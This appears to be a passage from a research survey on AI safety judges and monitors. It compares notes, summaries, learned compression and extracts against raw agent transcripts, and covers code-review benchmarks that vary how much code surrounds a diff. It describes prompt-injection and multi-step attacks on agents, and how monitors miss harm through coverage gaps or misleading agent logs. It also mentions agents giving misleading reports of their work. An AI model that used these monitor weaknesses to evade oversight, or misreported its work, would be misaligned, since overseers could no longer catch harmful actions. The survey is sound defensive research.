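In one test, a user asked an agent to find a strategy document, look up a contact, and email the document to that contact, all ordinary office tasks. The memory model noted that the document was confidential, then that the contact worked for another company, and the judge blocked the email. If the memory model had dropped the first fact, the judge could not have recovered it. This is a risk with any running memory, because the model has to select what to keep before later steps show which facts matter.

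The researchers compared judges that read the notes with judges that read the raw run. All the judges in the table use the small model Qwen3-4B.

| What the judge read | Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw run | None | 62.5% | 79.2% | 12,900 |
| Raw run | Judge | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Notes | None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7,300 |
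| Notes | Judge | 12.5% | 88.9% | 6,700 |
| Notes | Judge and memory | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

After training, the judge that read notes made fewer errors of both kinds than the judge that read the raw run, and it used about half as many tokens. This is fairly direct evidence that a judge can do well from a summary alone. Without training, the judge that read notes blocked every task, as did the larger GPT-5-mini, so stopping every attack doesn't show that either could recognize one.

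The test was small, though. It had 18 harmless tasks, and the attack rates are all multiples of 1/24, so the gap between 16.7% and 8.3% may be only two attacks. Results differed in the same direction in a larger test, in which attackers planted instructions in material the agent read. In that test, 0.7% of attacks succeeded against the trained notes-based system and 5.4% against the trained judge of the raw run. The agent completed 59.5% of harmless tasks with the notes-based system, 51.4% with the raw-run judge, and 62.2% with no judge.

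Shortening the notes too much undid the benefit. When Wang and colleagues doubled the training penalty for long notes, successful attacks rose from 8.3% to 20.8% and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 94.4% to 83.3%. When the memory model's instructions didn't refer to known attack patterns, 20.8% of the attacks by users succeeded. Recording what the user wanted mattered more against planted instructions, where leaving it out raised successful attacks from 0.7% to 7.5%.

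These results may not extend to long runs, since the attacks by users averaged only 3.4 turns. Training rewards the memory model when later verdicts are correct, but the reward shrinks to a quarter of its value with each turn. Keeping a fact that is used five turns later therefore earns about a thousandth of the reward for keeping one that is used immediately. This discount worked well on short attacks, but it barely rewards keeping evidence that becomes important hundreds of steps later.

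### Summaries of harmful computer sessions

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the two-stage summaries that Sumers and colleagues developed at Anthropic. In the study, agents carried out 52 malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall. An ordinary monitor gave a verdict at each step, and a task counted as detected if the monitor flagged any step. Detection rates were typically between 65% and 85%. Judging from the summaries instead improved detection by up to 13%. The newer of two Claude models gained more from the summaries.

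On 52 tasks, a difference of 13 percentage points would be about seven tasks. The larger problem is that the test measured detection only on malicious tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Wang and colleagues' experiment with untrained judges shows that notes can push a model into flagging everything. The summaries might have improved the monitor's judgment or only made it more suspicious.

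Summaries can also replace images. The detector in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) checks whether an agent's next action fits the user's task. It reads a short description of each earlier action and what changed on the screen, instead of old screenshots. A model writes these descriptions while the agent works, so they cause no delay. But they might omit a warning that was on the screen throughout, because it never changed.

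### Notes compared with the original words

A system that stores notes instead of the original text can do worse either because the notes lose information or because the system has trouble finding the right ones. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) kept the search system and the answering model fixed and changed only what the system stored. The study measured how well a model answered questions about long conversations, not whether it detected harm.

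In one version, the system stored the conversation word for word in overlapping chunks of 512 characters. In the other, a model read 40 turns at a time and wrote short notes, each with a supporting quotation, on facts, decisions, events and so on. For each question, the system retrieved up to 15 chunks or notes and gave them to GPT-4o.

| Test | Original words | Extracted notes |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, 699 questions | 43.9% correct | 28.0% correct |
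| LongMemEval-S, 500 questions | 67.4% correct | 45.4% correct |

Notes are shorter than chunks, so the answering model received less text when it read 15 of them. Giving it up to 60 notes raised accuracy on LoCoMo only from 28.0% to 29.2%. An also examined 58 questions that the model answered correctly from chunks but not from notes. The fact needed was missing from every note for 17 questions and survived only in raw text attached to a note for another 23. In a judge, the 17 would be called coverage misses, and they happened before anyone asked the question.

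A summary can change the meaning of an instruction by changing a few words. In one of the study's examples, a summary turned the instruction "Please use type hints everywhere" into a preference for type hints, dropping "everywhere". A safety judge would likewise miss a prohibition if a user forbade an agent to email anyone outside the company and the notes recorded only that the user preferred internal email. On a set of planted instructions and facts, a system using summaries reproduced the exact answer 14% of the time, compared with 91% for one that retrieved the original words.

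Notes did better when the facts fitted their format. In an artificial test where each fact matched one type of note, the system with notes correctly answered 81% of questions that required combining facts, while the matching systems with chunks answered about 25%. Ledger-based monitoring relies on the same advantage, because each form covers a single known kind of violation. Notes also helped on LoCoMo, where the model correctly declined 15.0% of unanswerable questions with notes and 6.5% with chunks, apparently because the chunks contained misleading passages that it repeated as fact. A harm judge that reads suspicious passages out of context could raise false alarms in a similar way.

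It is unclear how far the result carries over to judging harm. A specific question helps the system find the right chunk, but a judge checking only whether anything harmful happened gives the search much less to match against. The notes in this study were also general, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their memory model to keep facts about risk, and its notes worked better than the raw run. The finding is therefore evidence mainly against general-purpose notes.

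An evaluator can use both notes and the original chunks. When An stored them together, accuracy on LoCoMo was 42.5%, not significantly different from chunks alone. Reading the full conversations raised accuracy to 59.9%, but they averaged only about 26,000 tokens. On LongMemEval-S, with about 115,000 tokens per question, retrieved chunks scored 67.4%. The LongMemEval paper reported 60.6% for GPT-4o reading the full history, although a different model graded those answers. Selected chunks may therefore do worse than the full text when it is short and better when it is long.

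### Extracts that rules or the judge select

*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to cut each run to 50,000 characters, which a judge then reads once. A program labels every step as normal, a warning or an error, based on patterns in the step's output. It compacts tables and other structured data, and replaces repeated text with a short reference. If the run is still too long, the program trims the longest outputs, starting with normal steps and leaving errors until last. Within each output, it keeps the passages most similar to the task and the step's input, and avoids passages that repeat one another.

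The study tested this on failed runs, and the rules are better suited to analyzing failures than to finding harm. A harmful action often succeeds without an error, so its output would be among the first the program shortens. A leaked password or a planted instruction may have nothing to do with the task, so the program could drop it as irrelevant. The method keeps each step's input, so a harmful command would usually remain. In the shop's run, the judge would probably see the command that made the folder public but might not see the list of the folder's contents.

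The extracts worked well for finding failures. The researchers compared their system with AgentRx, which calls a model several times per run. Both systems used GPT-5-mini. On one set of 44 failed runs, each system found a fault in 43. The researchers' system located 64 of 77 failures to within three steps, compared with 35 for AgentRx, and cost about a sixth as much. The longest run had about 361,000 characters, so the judge received at most 14% of it. But the systems also used different prompts and procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using extracts. It also cannot show how often either system would find a fault in a successful run.

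Another approach lets the judge choose what to read. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), the judge starts without the transcript. It lists the violations worth checking for that task, then uses tools to retrieve parts of the record, including the full text of every screen. It may also pursue problems not on its list. It can therefore retrieve details that a summary would have dropped, such as on-screen text the agent never mentioned. A coverage miss still occurs if the judge never opens the relevant part.

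That judge cannot see the agent's reasoning or code, and it is instructed to rely on what happened rather than on anyone's account of it. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) gives a reason for such a restriction. Three open-weight models judged whether generated videos showed a requested event, such as a woman drinking from a mug. When they also received the video agent's log, they accepted 78% to 90% of clips in which the event was visibly missing. Leading closed models did not have this problem. The paper's remedy is to give the judge, for each requirement, only the evidence that can establish whether the video meets it.

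Tian and colleagues, however, found that monitors usually detected slightly more malicious tasks when they could read the agent's reasoning. The results probably differ because an agent that is openly following a harmful instruction states its purpose, while one that wrongly believes it has finished a job gives a misleading report. Extra material may also make no difference. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye and colleagues' judge did not catch any more safety violations when it was given the full service logs.

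### Learned compression alongside the full run

Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression, the method in *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives the judge both the raw transcript and a compressed version of it.

The compressor is a language model that reads the run followed by 16 learned markers. At each marker it produces a vector, a list of numbers that can depend on any part of the run. The judge, built from the same model, reads the run followed by the 16 vectors, and a small classifier turns its output into a probability that the run is unsafe. The researchers train the compressor and the classifier together on runs labelled safe or unsafe, so the vectors come to hold whatever information improves the verdict. People cannot read the vectors, which makes a verdict harder to check.

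Compression alone cannot cause a coverage miss, because the judge still has the raw run. But the experiments limited every run to 32,000 tokens, so this method would need another way to shorten the long coding sessions described earlier.

On ASSEBench, a collection of agent runs covering 15 types of risk, the method had higher recall than MAGE with all four models:

| Underlying model | Recall, MAGE | Recall, Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression |
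|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.2% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 84.6% |

With Qwen3-8B, overall accuracy also rose, from 83.1% to 91.6%, so Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression did not gain recall simply by flagging more runs. Its lead in accuracy on two other benchmarks was only about one point. In a supplementary test with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, MAGE was more accurate on one of those two benchmarks, at 92.0% to 86.1%. The comparison also somewhat favours Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression because it reads the finished run, while MAGE was built to judge each action before it happens.

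The gap between MAGE and the new method grew much wider as texts got longer. Hong and colleagues took 200 long texts from the LongSafety benchmark and made versions of each that ranged from almost no context to more than 8,000 words. As length increased, MAGE's safety rate, the benchmark's own score, fell from about 78% to 55%, while the new method's fell only from 79% to 76%. The rate for a fine-tuned judge that read only the raw text fell below 50%.

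A model had sorted the paragraphs of these texts by relevance, so the most useful evidence came first and each longer version added less relevant text after it. This order is especially hard for a running memory, which has to preserve the early evidence through every later update. The experiment shows that a running memory can fail to do this, but the drop might be smaller for a run in its natural order. Even the longest versions are much shorter than an agent's run of several hundred thousand tokens.

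To test what the vectors contribute, the researchers replaced the learned markers with random ones, which lowered accuracy on ASSEBench from 91.6% to 70.8%. Removing the compressed version lowered accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark of short agent runs, from 93.4% to 47.9%. This second drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the judge's language model had not been trained and had little to base a verdict on without the vectors. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same model scored 92.4% on the raw runs.

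A better test gave the judge vectors from a different run of similar length with the same correct verdict. If the vectors carried only a verdict, this swap would not have changed accuracy, but it fell from 92.1% to 82.5% on a third benchmark. The vectors therefore contain information about the particular run. Neither the swap nor the two ablations shows how well a judge would do from the vectors alone, which an evaluator would need to know before using them to shorten the input. Hong and colleagues expect that such a judge would miss important local details. The method currently does not reduce how much the judge reads, and it used 31.9 gigabytes of memory compared with 16.8 for MAGE.

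The judge also missed harms in text it had read. In one run, an agent searched hospital records for everyone with Huntington's disease and emailed the list to a doctor. The judge called this safe, probably because searching records and sending an email looks like routine work.

### Results by kind of evidence

Hong and colleagues also sorted LongSafety cases by how the evidence was distributed. In sparse cases, at most three passages in a longer, otherwise harmless text revealed the harm. In delayed cases, the judge had to connect an early clue with a consequence at least four turns later. In combined cases, no passage was harmful alone. The researchers left out cases that mixed these patterns. They tested every method with Qwen3-8B.

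MAGE had higher recall than the fine-tuned judge of the raw text on cases with sparse evidence, but slightly lower recall on cases with delayed or combined evidence. These differences are within the margin of error, so they are only weak evidence that a running memory helps most when a few important passages are surrounded by a lot of harmless text. Adding the learned vectors to the raw text raised recall on all three kinds of cases, with the largest gains over MAGE on delayed and combined evidence. The judge still missed more than a third of the unsafe cases of each kind.

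The table gives recall where a study measured it. "Not tested" means none of the studies compared here measured harm detection for that kind of evidence.

| What the judge reads | Sparse evidence | Delayed evidence | Combined evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text, fine-tuned judge (Hong and colleagues) | 45% | 39% | 35% |
| Running memory alone (Hong and colleagues) | 50% | 36% | 33% |
| Running memory alone (Wang and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Blocked 92% of attacks made of harmless-looking steps |
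| Raw text and 16 learned vectors (Hong and colleagues) | 61% | 63% | 61% |
| 16 learned vectors alone | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chunks, highest score kept (MALT test) | Probable gain, but evidence not sorted by kind | Not tested | Not tested |
| Two-stage summaries (Tian and colleagues) | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |
| General notes or retrieved chunks (An) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
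| Extracts selected by rules (Phan and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

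## Benchmarks of code review with and without code outside the diff

Developers normally propose changes to a program as *pull requests*, each with a diff, a title and a description, and a reviewer decides whether to accept the change. Several benchmarks test language models as reviewers, and some vary how much of the surrounding code the models receive.

### What a diff contains and omits

A diff groups the changes to each file into *hunks*. Each hunk marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, and usually includes three unchanged lines on either side of the changes. The diff omits the functions that the new lines call and the functions that call the changed code.

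Suppose the shop's website has a page where customers see their latest order, and a developer changes one line so that they can see older orders too:

```diff
- order = load_order(session.latest_order_id)
+ order = load_order(request.args["order_id"])
```

The old line took the order number from the server's record of the customer's visit. The new line takes it from the web address, which the customer can edit. This is a common way to build such a page, and it is safe if `load_order` checks that the order belongs to the person asking. Here it doesn't, because until now customers could not choose the number:

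```python
def load_order(order_id):
    return database.find("orders", order_id)
```

Any customer can now read anyone else's order. The function was safe as long as the server chose the number, and the new line would be safe if the function checked who owned the order. This is therefore a sequence harm caused by combination.

The diff would be identical if `load_order` did check the owner, so a judge that reads only the diff and passes the unsafe change has made a coverage miss.

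Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, found this pattern in a real automation platform. A change let users supply the identifier of a saved run, and an unchanged function looked up the run without checking which project it belonged to. A user with a valid identifier could therefore resume a run from someone else's project.

### How often the diff is enough

Estimates vary with what the researchers counted. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had software engineers label how much code a reviewer would have to see to write each of 1,505 review comments. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) sorted pull requests by whether reviewers had attached their comments to changed lines. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) had a model label the bugs in their benchmark, CRBugBench, which draws on public repositories and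 two very large private ones.

| Items | Diff is enough |
|---|---|
| Review comments in AACR-Bench | 50% |
| Pull requests in SWE-PRBench | 66% |
| Bugs from public repositories in CRBugBench | 46% |
| Bugs from private repositories in CRBugBench | 23% |
| New vulnerabilities found by Chen and colleagues | 7 of 12 |

Kumar's figure is probably too high, because a reviewer can attach a comment to a changed line after reading code elsewhere, and the comment seldom shows this. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change, though its method misses many such references. The low figure for private repositories matters for companies that plan to rely on public benchmarks.

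### Two cuts in SWE-PRBench

A review tool can omit the repository around a diff, as in the shop example, or omit parts of the diff itself when the change is large. SWE-PRBench does both, although Kumar calls its smallest input "diff only".

Kumar collected 350 pull requests and tested eight models on 100 of them, using human reviewers' comments as the reference answers. With the smallest input, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues the reviewers had flagged. The abstract gives the range as 15% to 31%, but no model in the detailed results scored below 21%.

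That input contained at most four changed files and 800 to 1,200 tokens of diff, plus a model-written summary. The median pull request changed six files, so at least two of them would not have reached the model. If the software chose four of the six at random, the model would receive the file containing a single-file fault 67% of the time, and both files needed to see a two-file fault 40% of the time. The software actually favours files with many changed lines, so a dangerous one-line change is among the most likely to be left out. Kumar's records mark every input as not truncated, because the software drops whole files instead of cutting them partway.

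A second input added code from around the changes, and a third also added outlines of the tests. Every model scored lower with either one than with the smallest input. Two models from Mistral scored slightly higher with the third input than with the second, although Kumar describes a steady decline. Recall makes up 40% of the score, which also counts precision and subtracts points for invented claims, so a model could find just as many issues and still score lower. Kumar reports each model's recall only for the smallest input.

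The table shows which issues accounted for the drop in the three models that Kumar analysed by type.

| Where the issue lies | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | 0.18 → 0.19 → 0.14 | 0.21 → 0.19 → 0.16 | 0.15 → 0.13 → 0.15 |
| Unchanged code in the same file | 0.22 → 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.20 → 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.08 → 0.06 |
| Files that depend on the change | 0.17 → 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.12 → 0.12 → 0.11 | 0.10 → 0.10 → 0.11 |

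The added code lowered the two stronger models' scores most on issues that involve unchanged code in the same file, where it should have helped. But Sonnet scored highest on those issues when it received the least surrounding code. The categories therefore may not measure what a reviewer needs to know, since they depend on where people placed their comments.

Kumar concludes that the models could not keep their attention on the changed lines. All three inputs were only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens long, so the loss of recall in long inputs described earlier can't be the reason. The way the software built the inputs suggests two other explanations. First, the surrounding code had a budget of at least 400 tokens, but the second input was only about 200 tokens longer than the first. If both figures are right, something else shrank, possibly the diff. Second, the software took the surrounding code from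 before the change, so the models read old code beside a diff that replaced some of it.

The benchmark is weak evidence about harm because reviewers comment on design, naming and missing tests as well as dangerous mistakes, and only one of the 350 pull requests was a security fix. Newer models have also replaced most of the eight models tested.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used known bugs as the reference answers. Its reviewers read the title, description and diff, and had no tools to look anything up. The two best systems each found about a third of 174 bugs. Some of the missed bugs may have been impossible to establish from the diff, so a miss was not necessarily a failure to spot a bug visible there. The paper describes a filter that removed bugs requiring outside context, but the filter's prompt asked a model only whether an earlier change might have introduced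 the bug.

### Correct verdicts with the wrong diagnosis

A reviewer can block a dangerous change for an unrelated reason. Chen and colleagues built MALPR-Bench to measure this, with 89 unsafe pull requests and 50 safe ones. For each unsafe request, they wrote down in advance the vulnerability a review must name and the facts in the code that establish it. Each review is scored separately on blocking the change, naming the vulnerability and supporting the claim with evidence.

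CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, was tested on 31 of the unsafe pull requests. It blocked 24 but named the right vulnerability in only 16, and blocked the other eight for something else. In the automation-platform case, it objected to how the page displayed secrets, but fixing that would have left the saved runs exposed.

CodeRabbit named 16 of the 24 vulnerabilities whose evidence was in the changed files, but none of the seven that required reading other files. With only seven cases, its true rate on these could still be as high as about 40%. They may also have been harder in other ways.

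Chen and colleagues also varied what a reviewer received. Their system, PRGuard, collects callers, definitions and functions with a similar role before it judges a change. They ran it on 19 unsafe pull requests, once with the diff alone and once with everything it normally collects. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, the extra context raised the number of vulnerabilities PRGuard named only from 13 to 14, but raised the number it supported with evidence from 6 to 12. With DeepSeek v4-pro, the number named rose from 10 to 12 and the number supported with evidence from 6 to 10. The models could often guess the vulnerability from the diff but needed other code to support it with evidence.

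The gain was larger when the vulnerability was a missing check. In that case the diff contains no line to object to, so a reviewer has to learn from other code that the check was necessary. On 12 such pull requests, GPT-5.5 blocked one from the diff alone, for the wrong reason, and DeepSeek blocked none. With the full system, GPT-5.5 blocked six and DeepSeek blocked five.

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that code outside the diff prevents misses. But the full system also had extra stages and a library of known vulnerability patterns, so the added code may not account for all of the improvement. In at least one of its blocks, each model still named the wrong problem. The full system also blocked 5 of the 50 safe pull requests with GPT-5.5 and 4 with DeepSeek. Without the same figures for the diff alone, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the system being more likely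 to block any pull request.

### Agents with access to the whole repository

Reviewing agents can search the repository themselves. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight models this way on SecPRBench, a set of 265 real changes that introduced vulnerabilities into nine projects, including Firefox. Each agent received the diff, the commit message (the developer's description of the change) and the full source code, but no hint about the flaw, and got credit only if it explained the cause of the vulnerability.

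Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6, and three other models did about as well as Grok. Together, the eight models found 242 of the 265 vulnerabilities.

Average recall was 63%. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a different problem in a file that was part of the flaw. Giving credit for naming the right file would have raised recall to about 88%.

Many of these wrong diagnoses are probably reading misses, but some may be coverage misses. In one case from Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, a change altered how a function numbered its tables. An unchanged caller elsewhere still passed numbers from the old system, so the function could open the wrong table. An agent that read only the changed function might warn about its table access in general terms without learning that the caller was out of date. The researchers would count that as a wrong diagnosis,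 although the agent had never seen the caller's code.

Recall fell as the flaw spread over more files, from 69.6% when one file was enough to explain it to 38.5% when the explanation required five or more. Diff size does not account for the drop, since among diffs of two to five files, recall was 76.5% for flaws in one file and 55.1% for flaws in several.

SecPRBench gave every agent the repository, so its results can't show how much repository access helped. The software used to run the model did affect recall. Running GPT-5.6 Sol inside OpenAI's security plugin lowered its recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's security software raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the changes it finished, but the median cost was about ten times as high.

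The model that graded the agents' reports also worked from extracts. It was given the relevant parts of the diff, cut off at 30,000 characters, and could not look anything up. Yang and colleagues checked 50 verdicts and found one that was correct but relied on code the grader had not been given.

Access to a repository doesn't ensure that an agent finds the right part of it. In CRBugBench, agents could explore the whole program, but their odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if the bug was visible in the diff. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of catching a bug that was not visible in the diff would have about a 72% chance of catching an otherwise similar bug that was.

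Chen and colleagues saw the same difficulty in a small test of OpenAI's Codex agent with unrestricted search. The agent named three of four vulnerabilities whose evidence was in the changed files. It named none of three whose evidence was in a similar function with no direct link to the change, although it blocked those pull requests in four of six reviews. An agent that follows calls from the changed code would never reach such a function.

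### Fixed excerpts and an agent's own search

AACR-Bench compares both ways of adding context on 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. In the simplest condition, a model reviewed one hunk at a time with only the pull request's title and description. Two other conditions added three excerpts from the repository, selected either by keyword or by *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what a passage means. In the last condition, Claude Code ran its own searches of the repository.

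| What the reviewer received | Claude Sonnet 4.5, recall | Claude Sonnet 4.5, precision | GPT-5.2, recall | GPT-5.2, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunk, title and description | 42.9% | 8.7% | 47.1% | 7.0% |
| The same, with three excerpts chosen by embeddings | 42.9% | 8.0% | 47.2% | 6.7% |
| Repository, searched by an agent | 10.1% | 39.9% | 3.0% | 9.9% |

The excerpts chosen by embeddings barely changed the scores. Zhang and colleagues report that keyword search lowered Claude's F1 score by 31%, but the drop probably comes from a labelling error. A model's overall recall should equal the weighted average of its recall on the three kinds of comment (those that require the hunk, the file or the repository). For keyword search, the averages match only if every row of overall results is labelled with the wrong model. With the rows reassigned, Claude's F1 score goes from 14.5% to 14.6%,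 and no model's score changes by more than 0.7 points.

The agent's low recall doesn't show that searching harmed its judgment, because a reviewer that reports only high-confidence findings will have low recall however much code it reads. With Claude, the agent wrote about one comment for every 11 hunks, whereas Claude without the agent wrote 19.

Zhang and colleagues also report that agents tend to do better on comments that require the whole repository than on those that require only the hunk. DeepSeek V3.2's recall was 8.0% on the first kind and 4.3% on the second, but GLM-4.7 did better on the second. In the agent results, Claude's overall recall of 10.1% is lower than its recall on each of the three kinds of comment, which is impossible if the figures describe the same run.

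Even without added code, GPT-5.2 matched 43% of the comments that supposedly required the whole repository, compared with 51% of those that required only the hunk. One reason may be that six models, including all five tested, drafted about three quarters of the reference comments, which engineers then checked. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether a model repeats its own earlier remarks. Only 53 of the 1,505 comments concern security.

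### Whether the findings conflict

Added code lowered scores in SWE-PRBench, made little difference in AACR-Bench when it came as fixed excerpts, and helped in MALPR-Bench. These results can all be true, because the studies added different code and measured different things. In the shop example, the few lines of `load_order` are enough to answer the question, while three passages that resemble the changed line might all come from other web pages. PRGuard looks for callers and for similar functions that contain the missing check, which excerpts selected by similarity would include only by chance.

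The relevance of the added code is therefore a plausible explanation, but none of these studies isolates it. SWE-PRBench offers some evidence against it, since scores fell most where code from the same file should have been most relevant, though the outdated code and the possibly smaller diff might account for that. The scoring also differs, so a reviewer that comments on more things after reading more code may lose precision on a benchmark of ordinary comments while catching more vulnerabilities.

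A direct test would use the same pull requests, model and scoring for three reviewers. One would get only the complete diff, another the diff and the unchanged function that determines whether the change is safe, and a third the diff and an irrelevant function of equal length. Each unsafe case would need a safe version with an identical diff, in which the unchanged function performs the check. A reviewer that used the function would flag only the unsafe version.

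### Recall on large changes

CRBugBench provides the clearest measurement of recall by diff size. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named 71.9% of the public bugs among its first five findings. Across all models, the odds of catching a bug fell by about 41% for each standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the number of changed lines. A bug with a 70% chance of being caught would have a 58% chance in a change one standard deviation larger on that scale. Yang and colleagues adjusted this estimate for the bug's type and severity, among other things. The agents had the complete diff, so truncation did not cause the drop.

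In SecPRBench, recall was also lower for changes to more than five files, but the link with size was weak. *SWR-Bench* (2025) reports a much steeper fall as the number of issues rises. One reviewing tool found 38% of the known issues in pull requests with one issue and 9% in those with five or more. This fall could reflect a limit on how many comments the tool writes as well as the size of the change.

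Reviewers on GitHub also comment less on each file in large changes. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) examined 330,000 pull requests and found that each additional file lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would cut those odds by 60%. Yet bugs that escaped review were least common in pull requests of around ten files, so the number of comments is a poor measure of how well reviewers checked a change.

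Some tools review a large change in parts. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) describes one that gives each file's diff to a separate agent. The agents can look up other code, within limits, but must not comment on other files. A harm that arises from edits to two files could become a structure loss, unless one agent looks up the other edit and reports the problem under its own file.

None of these studies measures how much recall a tool loses when it skips files or truncates a large diff, which would require running the same reviewer on both the full and the shortened version of each change. The benchmarks also leave out many of the changes where skipping or truncating would matter most. AACR-Bench excludes pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, and SecPRBench excludes changes with more than 2,000 lines or 30 files.
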